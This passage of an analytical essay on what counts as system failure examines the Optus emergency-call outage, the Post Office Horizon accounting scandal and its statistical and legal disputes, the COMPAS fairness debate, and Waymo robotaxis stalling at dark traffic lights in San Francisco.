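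A second company's monitoring did not reveal the problem either. Telstra, which answers emergency calls before passing them to the police, fire or ambulance service, told a parliamentary inquiry that it had detected no unusual change in the number of calls, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Its systems were working as intended, but they could not record the failure of calls that never reached them.

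Some customers alerted Optus's call centres early in the day, but The Edge Singapore reports that senior teams remained unaware of the outage for more than 13 hours. An independent review found that automated safeguards should have detected it within minutes. About 75% of the more than 600 emergency calls made through the affected part of the network failed, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*, which says the outage has been linked to multiple deaths. The roughly 450 failed calls were too few to stand out in a national total, but measuring emergency calls in that part of the network alone would have shown a success rate of about 25%.

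## The Post Office Horizon accounting system

Nobody disputed that emergency calls had failed in the Australian outage, but the subpostmasters who ran Britain's local post offices spent almost twenty years arguing over whether their accounting system had failed. They worked under contract to the Post Office and kept their accounts on Horizon, which the Post Office introduced around 2000 and the technology company Fujitsu operated. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the subpostmaster. About 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

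Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in north Wales, reported problems with Horizon in 2000 and lost his contract in 2003 after refusing to accept liability for shortfalls. He later led a group of subpostmasters who sued the Post Office. Their case produced the most detailed account of the system, *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019), a High Court ruling on how Horizon worked and what could go wrong with it.

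### How Horizon produced a shortfall

Horizon recorded counter transactions such as stamp sales, bill payments and bank withdrawals. Each branch did its accounts in trading periods of four or five weeks. Horizon started from the cash and stock at the beginning of the period, applied every recorded change, and calculated what should be there at the end. The subpostmaster then counted what was actually there.

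A shortfall can therefore mean that money is missing or that the calculated figure is wrong. Suppose a branch should have £6,000 in cash. A clerk enters a £500 withdrawal by mistake, which lowers Horizon's figure to £5,500, and then reverses it, which should restore the figure to £6,000. One of Horizon's bugs counted the value of a reversal twice, so the figure would instead rise to £6,500. The subpostmaster, with £6,000 in the till, would appear to be £500 short although no money was missing. Fujitsu introduced this bug in a software update, having failed to catch it in testing.

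The contract required the subpostmaster to make good a shortfall at the end of the period. He could pay at once or ask for time, in which case the Post Office might deduct the sum from his pay over 12 months. The Post Office treated the money as a debt even if he disputed it.

### Three explanations for one number

The subpostmasters said Horizon was producing false shortfalls. The Post Office blamed their carelessness, fault or crime. Fujitsu, which had the best view of the software, usually supported the Post Office. In an earlier judgment from the same litigation, reproduced in *Post Office Group Litigation*, the judge considered the case of a Mrs Stubbs, whose MP had obtained a promise of a full investigation. As far as the judge could tell, the investigation consisted of Fujitsu asserting there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

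Meanwhile, Fujitsu's engineers were recording bugs in thousands of internal reports. Fraser thought they also used "user error" as a catch-all explanation unless someone ruled it out to their satisfaction. The later public inquiry found, in the first volume of its report, that Fujitsu employees knew the system had bugs and Post Office officials should have known.

A small dispute at a branch in Lepton, in October 2012, shows how the three explanations could be tested. A customer paid a phone bill of £76.09, and the Post Office's management records indicated that the subpostmaster had then reversed the payment. The Post Office charged him the amount and he paid, but he denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data, a separate and more complete record that includes the keys pressed in the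 branch, and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment.

The Post Office did not normally check the audit data before deciding who was responsible for a discrepancy. Its lawyers argued that doing so every time would be slow and expensive, and Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds per request above an annual allowance. Fraser accepted that most routine corrections did not require the audit data. But he saw no good reason not to check it when a subpostmaster seriously disputed a shortfall, and certainly none when the Post Office was prosecuting a subpostmaster.

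Even a record of a branch's transactions had to be read with some care, because Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into the older version of Horizon without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu witnesses at first denied this, but accepted it before the trial, after a witness called Roll described doing it himself.

### What "robust" meant

For years the Post Office had answered critics by saying that no computer system is perfect but that Horizon was "robust". One of the questions the two sides agreed for the trial asked how far Horizon was robust and "extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls in branches", but they had not agreed on what "robust" meant. When Fraser asked for definitions during closing speeches, the subpostmasters' lawyers said they could define it only by the rest of the question. The Post Office asked for more time and sent in a document after the trial ended.

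Each side also had an IT expert who defined robustness. Coyne, for the subpostmasters, defined it as the ability to withstand adverse conditions and perform correctly in any scenario, with effective handling of errors. Worden, for the Post Office, said that a system is robust against particular risks, such as power cuts, user errors or fraud, and that robustness means addressing the risks of being imperfect. Fraser thought the two definitions were much the same. He settled on defining robustness as a system's ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, which depends on how effectively it manages the risks and consequences of its imperfections.

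By this definition, a robust system can still produce some false shortfalls. The two experts agreed that Horizon was "relatively robust" compared with other computer systems they had known, and that it had generally improved. Even if this was true, it was little help to a subpostmaster who needed to know whether one account was correct, because robustness describes how a system copes across all its work.

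The sides also disagreed about what counted as part of Horizon. Worden included human checks among its safeguards, such as subpostmasters noticing mistakes and the Post Office issuing "transaction corrections" to put accounts right. Fraser excluded these because the parties had defined Horizon as the computers, software and communications equipment. He reasoned that if ten safeguards in a program all fail and a complaints department then repairs the damage, the department's efficiency is not evidence that the program is robust.

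That was the right answer to the agreed question. Engineers often have good reasons to treat people as part of a system, but doing so would not obviously have helped the Post Office. The system would then have included both the staff who corrected mistakes and those who demanded disputed sums without reading the audit data.

Fraser relied partly on the number of transactions that needed human attention. Fujitsu said that staff had to close more than 10,000 a week by hand because Horizon's records did not match those of a bank or another client. Coyne, who had designed banking systems, thought this was far too many, and Fraser agreed. But that was a small share of the roughly 48 million transactions customers made each week in 2017, and a mismatch might begin with a lost message from a bank rather than a fault in Horizon. Judging whether the number was too high would require knowing how many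 banking transactions Horizon handled and how often mismatches occur in similar systems.

### Which bugs counted

Before the trial, the Post Office had admitted two bugs and said that it had corrected their effects. By the end of the trial, it had admitted far more. The experts agreed that 12 bugs may have had a financial effect on branch accounts. In their joint statement, they gave a range of 12 to 29 for the number of bugs with strong evidence of a lasting discrepancy. The upper figure probably came from Coyne, who revised it under cross-examination to 13, then 21 and finally 22. The Post Office emphasised these changes, but Fraser accepted Coyne's explanation that some of the 29 related to other questions in the trial.

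Part of the gap came from a disagreement over what counted as an effect. Worden distinguished lasting effects from transient ones, and he treated an error as transient if the Post Office eventually corrected it, even several months later. Fraser gave the example of a bug that creates a false loss of £999.99, which investigators identify after a few weeks and the Post Office refunds. Under Worden's approach, the bug has no effect on the branch's accounts.

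This may seem reasonable to someone who looks only at the Post Office's final accounts, because the money ends up in the right place. But if the trading period ends before the correction arrives, the subpostmaster has to pay £999.99 or go into debt. Fraser counted the bug because the question was whether bugs could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and this one had.

Some bugs affected only certain kinds of branch. The Dalmellington bug, named after one of the places it affected, occurred in "outreach" branches, a small part of the network. It had probably been present for five years before anyone discovered it in 2015, and it affected one branch five times. Another bug affected only foreign exchange, so subpostmasters who never sold foreign currency were safe from it. A third could occur only if someone was logged in at two terminals at once.

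### Two chances in a million

Worden also tried to show by arithmetic that bugs could not explain much of what the subpostmasters had lost. The Post Office had an average of 13,560 branches over 19 years, so Horizon had produced roughly 3 million monthly accounts (13,560 × 12 × 19). He imagined a bug that had occurred 16 times, with an average loss of £1,000.

The claimants' branches were smaller than average, with about 165 customer transactions a day against 439. Worden assumed that this made them less likely to be hit, by a factor of about 0.37, which had the same effect as raising the 3 million accounts to 8 million. The chance that this bug would hit a given claimant's branch in a given month was therefore 16 in 8 million, or 2 in a million. (His first report said 2 in 10 million, which he corrected as a typing error.) For even a one in ten chance of being hit, there would have to be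 50,000 such bugs:

50,000 × 16 ÷ 8,000,000 = 1/10

Worden's calculation was about an account chosen at random, but he then applied it to a subpostmaster who already had a £1,000 shortfall and blamed Horizon for it. He wrote that with fewer than 50,000 such bugs, "the chances of his assertion being correct are less than one in ten".

That doesn't follow. The first figure is the probability that a bug causes a shortfall in a random account. The subpostmaster needs the probability that a bug was the cause, given that there is a shortfall. For a set of similar unexplained shortfalls, this is

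P(bug | shortfall) = shortfalls caused by bugs ÷ all shortfalls

The denominator includes shortfalls caused by theft and by mistakes at the counter, but leaves out the millions of accounts that balanced. Suppose there were 30 bugs like Worden's, each of which occurred 16 times. Together they would have caused 480 false shortfalls in 3 million accounts. The answer for one subpostmaster then depends on how many similar shortfalls had other causes:

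| Similar shortfalls with other causes | Chance that a bug hit a random account | Chance that a bug caused a given shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 in 6,250 | 80% |
| 480 | 1 in 6,250 | 50% |
| 4,800 | 1 in 6,250 | 9% |

The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody at the trial knew the real ones. But the middle column is the same in every row, so a court could not use it to work out which row applied. The same argument would clear every subpostmaster of theft if thefts of £1,000 were as rare as bugs among 3 million accounts.

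Worden's threshold was also very high. He would have given a subpostmaster a one-in-ten chance of being right only if Horizon had contained 50,000 bugs that each caused 16 errors. That would have been 800,000 errors in total, more than one for every four accounts Horizon ever produced.

He had a better argument about the total. The claimants' accounting losses came to £18.7 million. At £16,000 per bug, it would take nearly 1,200 bugs to produce that sum, even if every error fell on a claimant. This is a reason to doubt that a few known bugs explained all the losses. But the argument depends on a complete count of the errors, and Fujitsu could not have counted errors it had blamed on users or had not yet discovered. The argument also can't show which of the losses were real.

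### Why the judge rejected the calculation

Fraser called Worden's method "wholly flawed". Worden had assumed that bugs affect branches at random, but the Dalmellington and foreign exchange bugs did not. When the Post Office's barrister compared being hit by a bug to being struck by lightning, Coyne replied that it would be very unusual for lightning to strike one person five times. Worden had also treated the claimants as a random sample of subpostmasters with small branches, although they had joined the case because they had shortfalls they could not explain.

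Fraser also found the reasoning circular. Worden had dismissed the idea of 50,000 serious bugs partly on the grounds that Horizon had a good record over 18 years, but the trial was supposed to establish how good that record was. Fraser thought the correct approach was to examine the evidence on whether a bug existed at a particular branch in a particular period, what it did and what else could have caused the discrepancy. Reports of no trouble in millions of other accounts would not settle those questions.

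Fraser went further and said he would have refused permission for a statistician to give evidence. This seems too strong, because a statistician could have explained in a few minutes that the calculation answered the wrong question. Fraser also wondered whether Worden should have added the probabilities of two separate bugs, though he made clear that this was not a reason for his decision. Adding them gives an excellent approximation of the chance that either bug occurs when both are so rare.

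Fraser had other reasons for preferring Coyne. Coyne and his team had looked at about 7,500 of Fujitsu's internal reports, almost ten times as many as Worden. Worden had also said he had "established" that Roll could not have inserted transactions unseen, and he kept to that view in his second report, although Fujitsu witnesses had by then accepted that Roll was right. Fraser did note that Worden had himself found some bugs that neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office had admitted.

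Fraser's judgment found a "material risk" that Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, as The Independent's *The key events leading up to Post Office inquiry report publication* records. He left for later trials the question of whether a bug had caused any particular claimant's loss. The Post Office settled with 555 subpostmasters for £58 million, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions.

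### If the operator decides what failed

Most of this dispute was about evidence, since nobody argued that an accounting system works correctly when it records a debt that doesn't exist. At Lepton, the Post Office and the subpostmaster could both accept that Horizon had failed if it recorded a reversal he hadn't made. The audit data showed that he hadn't made it. His belief that the record was wrong was good evidence of a failure, though it didn't make it one, and nobody would have investigated without it.

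If failure were defined by the operator's judgment, Horizon would wrongly have been counted as working. The Post Office had decided that the subpostmaster owed £76.09, and he had paid, so its books would have shown a settled debt and no failure. The Post Office could report a good record because that record left out the disputed errors, just as a cloud provider's monitoring can show a healthy service while users are locked out.

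The Post Office also had a financial interest. It put money that it could not attribute to a branch or a client into a suspense account, and after three years it could credit that money to its own profits. The subpostmasters' lawyers argued that money paid to cover a false shortfall could end up there, and Fraser accepted the logic. This is a good reason not to let the Post Office decide which shortfalls were real, though it doesn't prove that anyone kept quiet for profit.

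Letting users decide whether Horizon had failed would have worked better at Lepton, but counting complaints has the same faults here as it did for the cash machine. The count would include subpostmasters who blamed Horizon for their own typing mistakes and miss any who blamed themselves for a shortfall caused by a bug and paid it. The High Court, which Randell would call a judgemental system, did better than either side, mainly because it had the internal reports and could question the people who wrote them.

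### The presumption that computers work

Subpostmasters in the criminal courts also faced the presumption in English law that a computer is working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 1999, criminal courts applied almost the opposite rule. Section 69 of a 1984 Act required proof that a computer had been operating properly before a court could admit its records. Marshall (2020), in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, explains that people increasingly saw such requirements as cumbersome and hard to meet.

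The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended the repeal in 1997 and relied on an older presumption that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". It said that these instruments included computers, according to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies.

The presumption allows a defendant to produce contrary evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of it. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* says the people prosecuted had no means of rebutting the presumption. A subpostmaster could show the court that her cash didn't match Horizon's figure, but the prosecution used the same mismatch as evidence that she had stolen the money.

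The dependability researchers Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* that neither section 69 nor the presumption that replaced it reflects how software behaves. Both treat the whole computer as either working properly or not, but Horizon could process 6 million transactions in a day and mishandle a single reversal. There was no broken part for an inspector to find, and Horizon could have passed a test with ordinary transactions.

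Ladkin and Littlewood later wrote a briefing with other researchers and lawyers on the presumption's "unforeseen and unjust consequences" (Bohm, Christie and colleagues, 2022, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*). Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, adds that nobody intended the presumption to admit every kind of electronic evidence, and that computer scientists have no accepted presumption that all software is reliable. He doubts that even the traditional instruments should keep the benefit of the presumption, since software now controls most of them.

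Keeping some presumption that computers work correctly has practical advantages. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) notes that computer records appear in cases ranging from complex frauds to the mass prosecution of driving offences. If the prosecution had to prove that every phone log and speed camera was reliable, courts would spend a great deal of time on records that nobody doubts. A defendant with no real defence could also delay a case by demanding proof that irrelevant software worked.

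A return to section 69 would not necessarily have saved the subpostmasters either. Someone would have had to testify that Horizon was working properly, and the obvious witness was a Fujitsu employee. In the later civil case, Fujitsu's witnesses at first gave the court a false account of what its staff could do.

Fraser's approach to the audit data suggests a compromise. Courts could accept undisputed computer records without special proof. If a defendant gave a specific reason to doubt a record, such as a shortfall she couldn't explain, the prosecution would have to disclose the known bugs, the history of changes and the most complete record of what happened, and then show that the disputed record was reliable. Courts would still have to decide how much doubt is enough, and if they demanded expert evidence at that stage, defendants would be no better off than before.

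### The reviews in late 2026

The UK government opened a review of the presumption in January 2025 with *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence covering England and Wales. The call had closed by September 2026, but the government does not appear to have published a response or changed the law. In *A framework to update the Common Law presumption*, Thimbleby (2025) proposes regulating digital technology and its developers as well as reforming the law.

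The public inquiry is also unfinished. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, on the scandal's human impact and on compensation. The Cabinet Office keeps a public record of the government's progress on the recommendations, last updated on 13 October 2026 (*Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*, 2026).

Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest date for the rest of the report and described even that as very unlikely. The police were waiting for the remaining volumes before recommending charges. At the end of November 2026, headlines collected by NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* reported that the police investigation had 15 suspects. The remaining volumes had apparently still not been published.

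## The COMPAS risk score and incompatible definitions of error

COMPAS is an American program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Both sides in the dispute over whether it was biased analysed the same records, whereas in the Horizon dispute the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence.

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its developer, Northpointe, designed the main score to predict whether a person would commit a new offence within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The defendant answers a 137-item questionnaire about such things as past arrests, work and housing, but not race. Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances* maintains that most of the items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score.

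Judges, probation officers and parole officers use the scores. Broward County in Florida used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The defendant answers the questions, but the service is for the judge, so the defendant is an affected party. Anyone he might harm if released is also an affected party.

### One set of records, two conclusions

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, and matched them to court and jail records. They calculated error rates from 7,214 people with at least two years of follow-up. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They combined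 the medium and high scores into one "higher risk" category.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those labelled higher risk, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

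ProPublica based its charge of bias on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely to get a low-risk one. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion. The company's defence relied on the last row, which shows that defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova found that defendants with the same individual score also reoffended at similar rates in each group.

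The rows measure different things. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to label him higher risk anyway. A judge who sees a higher-risk label wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend. At the Horizon trial, Worden answered the wrong one of two similar questions, but here both questions are reasonable.

When ProPublica counted only the high scores as higher risk, the false positive rates were 16% for black defendants and 5% for white ones. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

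### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova showed that a gap of this kind was unavoidable. Suppose a program labels everyone in a group of N people as either low or higher risk. Her result uses four quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program labels low risk.
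- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels higher risk.

The group contains pN reoffenders, and the program labels (1 − FNR) × pN of them higher risk. For each of these correct labels there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, because a share PPV of all higher-risk labels are correct and the remaining 1 − PPV are wrong. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of non-reoffenders, gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

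FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only p/(1 − p) can differ between them. For example, take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled higher risk | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 200 | 120 |
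| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A higher-risk label is right 60% of the time in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in both. But people who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a higher-risk label in the first group as in the second.

The designers could make the false positive rates equal only by giving up equal PPVs or equal false negative rates. If they raised the second group's false positive rate to 40%, the program would wrongly label 280 of that group's 700 non-reoffenders as higher-risk. Only 180 of the 460 people with that label would then reoffend, or 39%, so a judge who took it to mean a 60% chance of reoffending would badly overestimate the risk. For the second option, Chouldechova calculates that if Broward's black defendants had the same PPV and false positive rate as its white defendants, the program would have to miss around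 70% of black reoffenders, up from 28%.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, since p/(1 − p) is then the same for both groups. It also disappears if the program never labels a non-reoffender higher risk, because 1 − PPV is then zero. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for numerical scores. It requires each score to match the actual reoffending rate in both groups, and it requires the two groups' reoffenders to have the same average score, and likewise their non-reoffenders. Scores can meet all these conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can come close only if one of these is nearly true. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.

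A more accurate program would give far fewer people a wrong label. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the example would fall to 10% for the first group and about 4% for the second, but the first group's rate would still be more than twice as high.

### What the data cannot settle

Anyone with the Broward records can calculate the false positive rates and the predictive values, and should get the same answers as ProPublica and Northpointe. Each criterion is objective in that sense, but the records don't determine which one a court should use. The managers and crews of the London ambulance service also had conflicting requirements, though enough ambulances near every patient could have satisfied both groups. No similar remedy would satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe while the base rates differ and the program makes mistakes.

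The choice of criterion can therefore decide the argument before anyone looks at the numbers. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar who studied the exchange, lists the choice of error measure among the strategies people used in it. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) describes choosing among fairness criteria as a normative judgement about which biases to reduce.

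That judgement should depend partly on what happens to people with a higher-risk label. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives them the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is then

(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates)

If the minimum were release and the maximum ten months in jail, then at Broward's rates black non-reoffenders would spend about two months longer in jail on average. But she points out that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help. If a higher-risk label got a defendant a place on a job training course, the defendant might be glad of a false positive, and people might worry more about those wrongly labelled low risk.

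So asking defendants, victims and judges to choose a criterion "for COMPAS" would be too vague. They would need to know what the court planned to do with the label and roughly how many people each option would affect. They could form an opinion about 120 people wrongly kept in jail much more easily than about predictive parity (equal PPVs). They might still disagree, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each group's opinion.

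### Are these good tests of fairness?

Some researchers think the conflict matters less than it seems, because several of the conflicting criteria are poor tests of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that error rates depend heavily on how risk is spread within a group, so they are weak evidence of whether a court applied the same standard to everyone.

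In one of their examples, given here with invented numbers, a group contains 400 defendants who would not reoffend, and judges detain 100 of them, so the false positive rate is 25%. Prosecutors then start pursuing minor drug offences in that group and charge another 100 people who would not reoffend, all of whom judges release before trial. The false positive rate falls to 20%, which counts as an improvement in the group's treatment by this measure, even though the same 100 people are still in jail and another 100 now face charges.

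Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same objection to Northpointe's measure, since the PPV also depends on how risk is distributed. They would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone, so two people with a 30% risk would get the same decision. In Broward, the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates would be to detain white defendants at lower levels of risk than black defendants, which many people would find hard to defend.

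This is a strong argument against requiring equal error rates, but it doesn't settle what the threshold should be. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's simplest model, a court should detain someone when the risk exceeds the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If the benefit is twice the cost, the threshold is 50%. A defendant with a job to lose and a shopkeeper who has just been robbed will probably disagree about that ratio. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that choosing the threshold is a policy decision, and that a court might reasonably set a higher one for single parents.

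Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses coins to make a more general argument. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. The program reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, each room has 10 heads and 10 tails. But the results for the two rooms differ:

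| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The program ignores the rooms and uses the best possible evidence, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone in room B, whose coins are just harder to predict. Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require any of these figures to be equal, even when the base rates are equal. Of the eleven criteria he considers, only calibration within groups remains a possible requirement. Under that criterion, a score of 60% means a 60% chance in either room.

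The example shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair. But Hedden says that coins in rooms are not much like defendants, since the room a person is in has not affected their schooling or how often the police stop them. He also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply in which she and three colleagues argue that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints.

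Calibrated scores can still be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away black applicants and so scores everyone by postcode alone. If black and white residents of each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still refuses creditworthy people who live in poor areas.

COMPAS also failed a calibration test for men and women in Broward. Women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time, so a judge who treated them alike would have been too hard on the women. The score was biased against women by the same standard, calibration, that supported Northpointe's defence on race. Northpointe offered a separate risk assessment for women, but the county did not use it.

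Even calibration may not be necessary for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people don't think a lack of calibration is enough to show unfair bias. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a condition that keeps some of calibration's useful properties and is compatible with equal error rates in some nontrivial cases. Their result is consistent with the earlier proofs because the condition is weaker than calibration.

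### Arrests are not the same as crimes

Both sides used new arrests to measure reoffending, but many offenders are never caught. In the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, arrest data can distort both the base rates and the error rates.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 500 who reoffend, and police arrest 400 of the reoffenders in the first group and 300 in the second. The recorded base rates are 40% and 30%, although the true rate is 50% in both groups. Every reoffender who had a higher-risk label but was not arrested also appears in the records as a false positive.

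The dispute over COMPAS is partly about evidence, because arrest records may reflect policing as well as offending. If black and white defendants actually reoffended at equal rates, the criteria would not have to conflict, and the apparent need to choose between them would come from the policing. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider bias in arrest data perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair prediction. They think it is worst for drug offences, where American police are more likely to arrest black and Hispanic offenders than white ones. Arrests for violent crime seem more reliable, because their racial pattern is close to what victims report. In Broward, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. This suggests that some of the difference in reoffending rates is real, though Corbett-Davies and Goel add that such differences are a product of past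 discrimination.

### Is unfairness a failure of service?

If a system fails whenever it disappoints a stakeholder, COMPAS failed in Broward. Any imperfect replacement would fail too, as long as the base rates differed and each criterion had a stakeholder who held it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) considers "meeting stakeholder expectations" as a definition of whether an AI system works, but rejects it as too broad because it mixes wider ethical concerns with performance. The paper separates the two because people often debate a product's ethics without checking that it works, and a product that doesn't work has few benefits to weigh against its harms.

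There is a case against COMPAS on performance alone, and it applies to defendants of every race. ProPublica found that the program ranked a random pair of defendants correctly 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Northpointe objected that this figure included people with less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defends including them because the method takes time into account. But Northpointe's own study had reported 68%, which is also below the 70% it cited as a rule of thumb for satisfactory performance.

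Whether the unequal error rates are also a failure of service depends on the function of COMPAS. If its function is to estimate risk, those rates don't show that it failed, and ProPublica's objection is to how courts use the estimates. If its function is to help courts treat defendants fairly, then correct service includes some standard of fairness. The wheelchair manufacturer preferred a narrow description of its product's function, and a company that sells risk scores has an incentive to do the same. Raji and colleagues don't accept a vendor's claims as a complete definition of its product's function, because the vendor can choose a specification that doesn't solve the problem.

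A county could settle the question for its own courts by setting a limit in the contract, such as a maximum difference of five percentage points between the false positive rates of any two racial groups. Broward's gap of 21 points would then be a failure that anyone could check. Without such a limit, defendants can still object that the county bought the wrong program, and Northpointe could not answer that objection by showing that the program met its specification.

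## Driverless cars that stop as designed

A product can also meet its specification and still block a street. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Many of them were waiting for a person to confirm that they could cross, as their designers had intended, and the cause was apparently not a broken part.

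### How a cautious design blocked junctions

When a traffic light is out, a Waymo car is supposed to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns to go. Sometimes the car first requests confirmation from a remote human assistant that it may cross, and it stays stopped until it gets an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

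Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. Some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. At about 5.55 p.m., Waymo stopped taking passengers and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to the depot.

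This can happen without any fault in a car. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 24. The queue grows by four a minute. After ten minutes 40 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait two minutes. After half an hour the wait is six minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, though the company said it could provide more assistance when demand rose.

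### What Waymo and the city counted

San Francisco replied to Waymo's filing on behalf of its fire, police, emergency and transport departments, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two sides counted different things:

| Counted by | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Dark traffic lights that its cars crossed that day | More than 7,000 |
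| Waymo | Cars that drove in the affected area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 |
| Waymo | Stops of two minutes or more in that area and period | 1,593 |
| SFMTA | Reported incidents with a specific location, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42 |
| SFMTA | Fire and ambulance responses that Waymo cars hampered | 3 |

All of these figures could be correct. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could usually cope with a dark traffic light. But Waymo doesn't say how long the cars waited before crossing, so a crossing after a ten-minute wait may count as a success.

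The count of 1,593 stops uses the Commission's definition, under which a car has stopped for at least 120 seconds and can't go on without outside help. Waymo says the count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. They probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

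The city recorded 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The true number was probably higher, because staff were too busy to record everything. But the city admits that it can be hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

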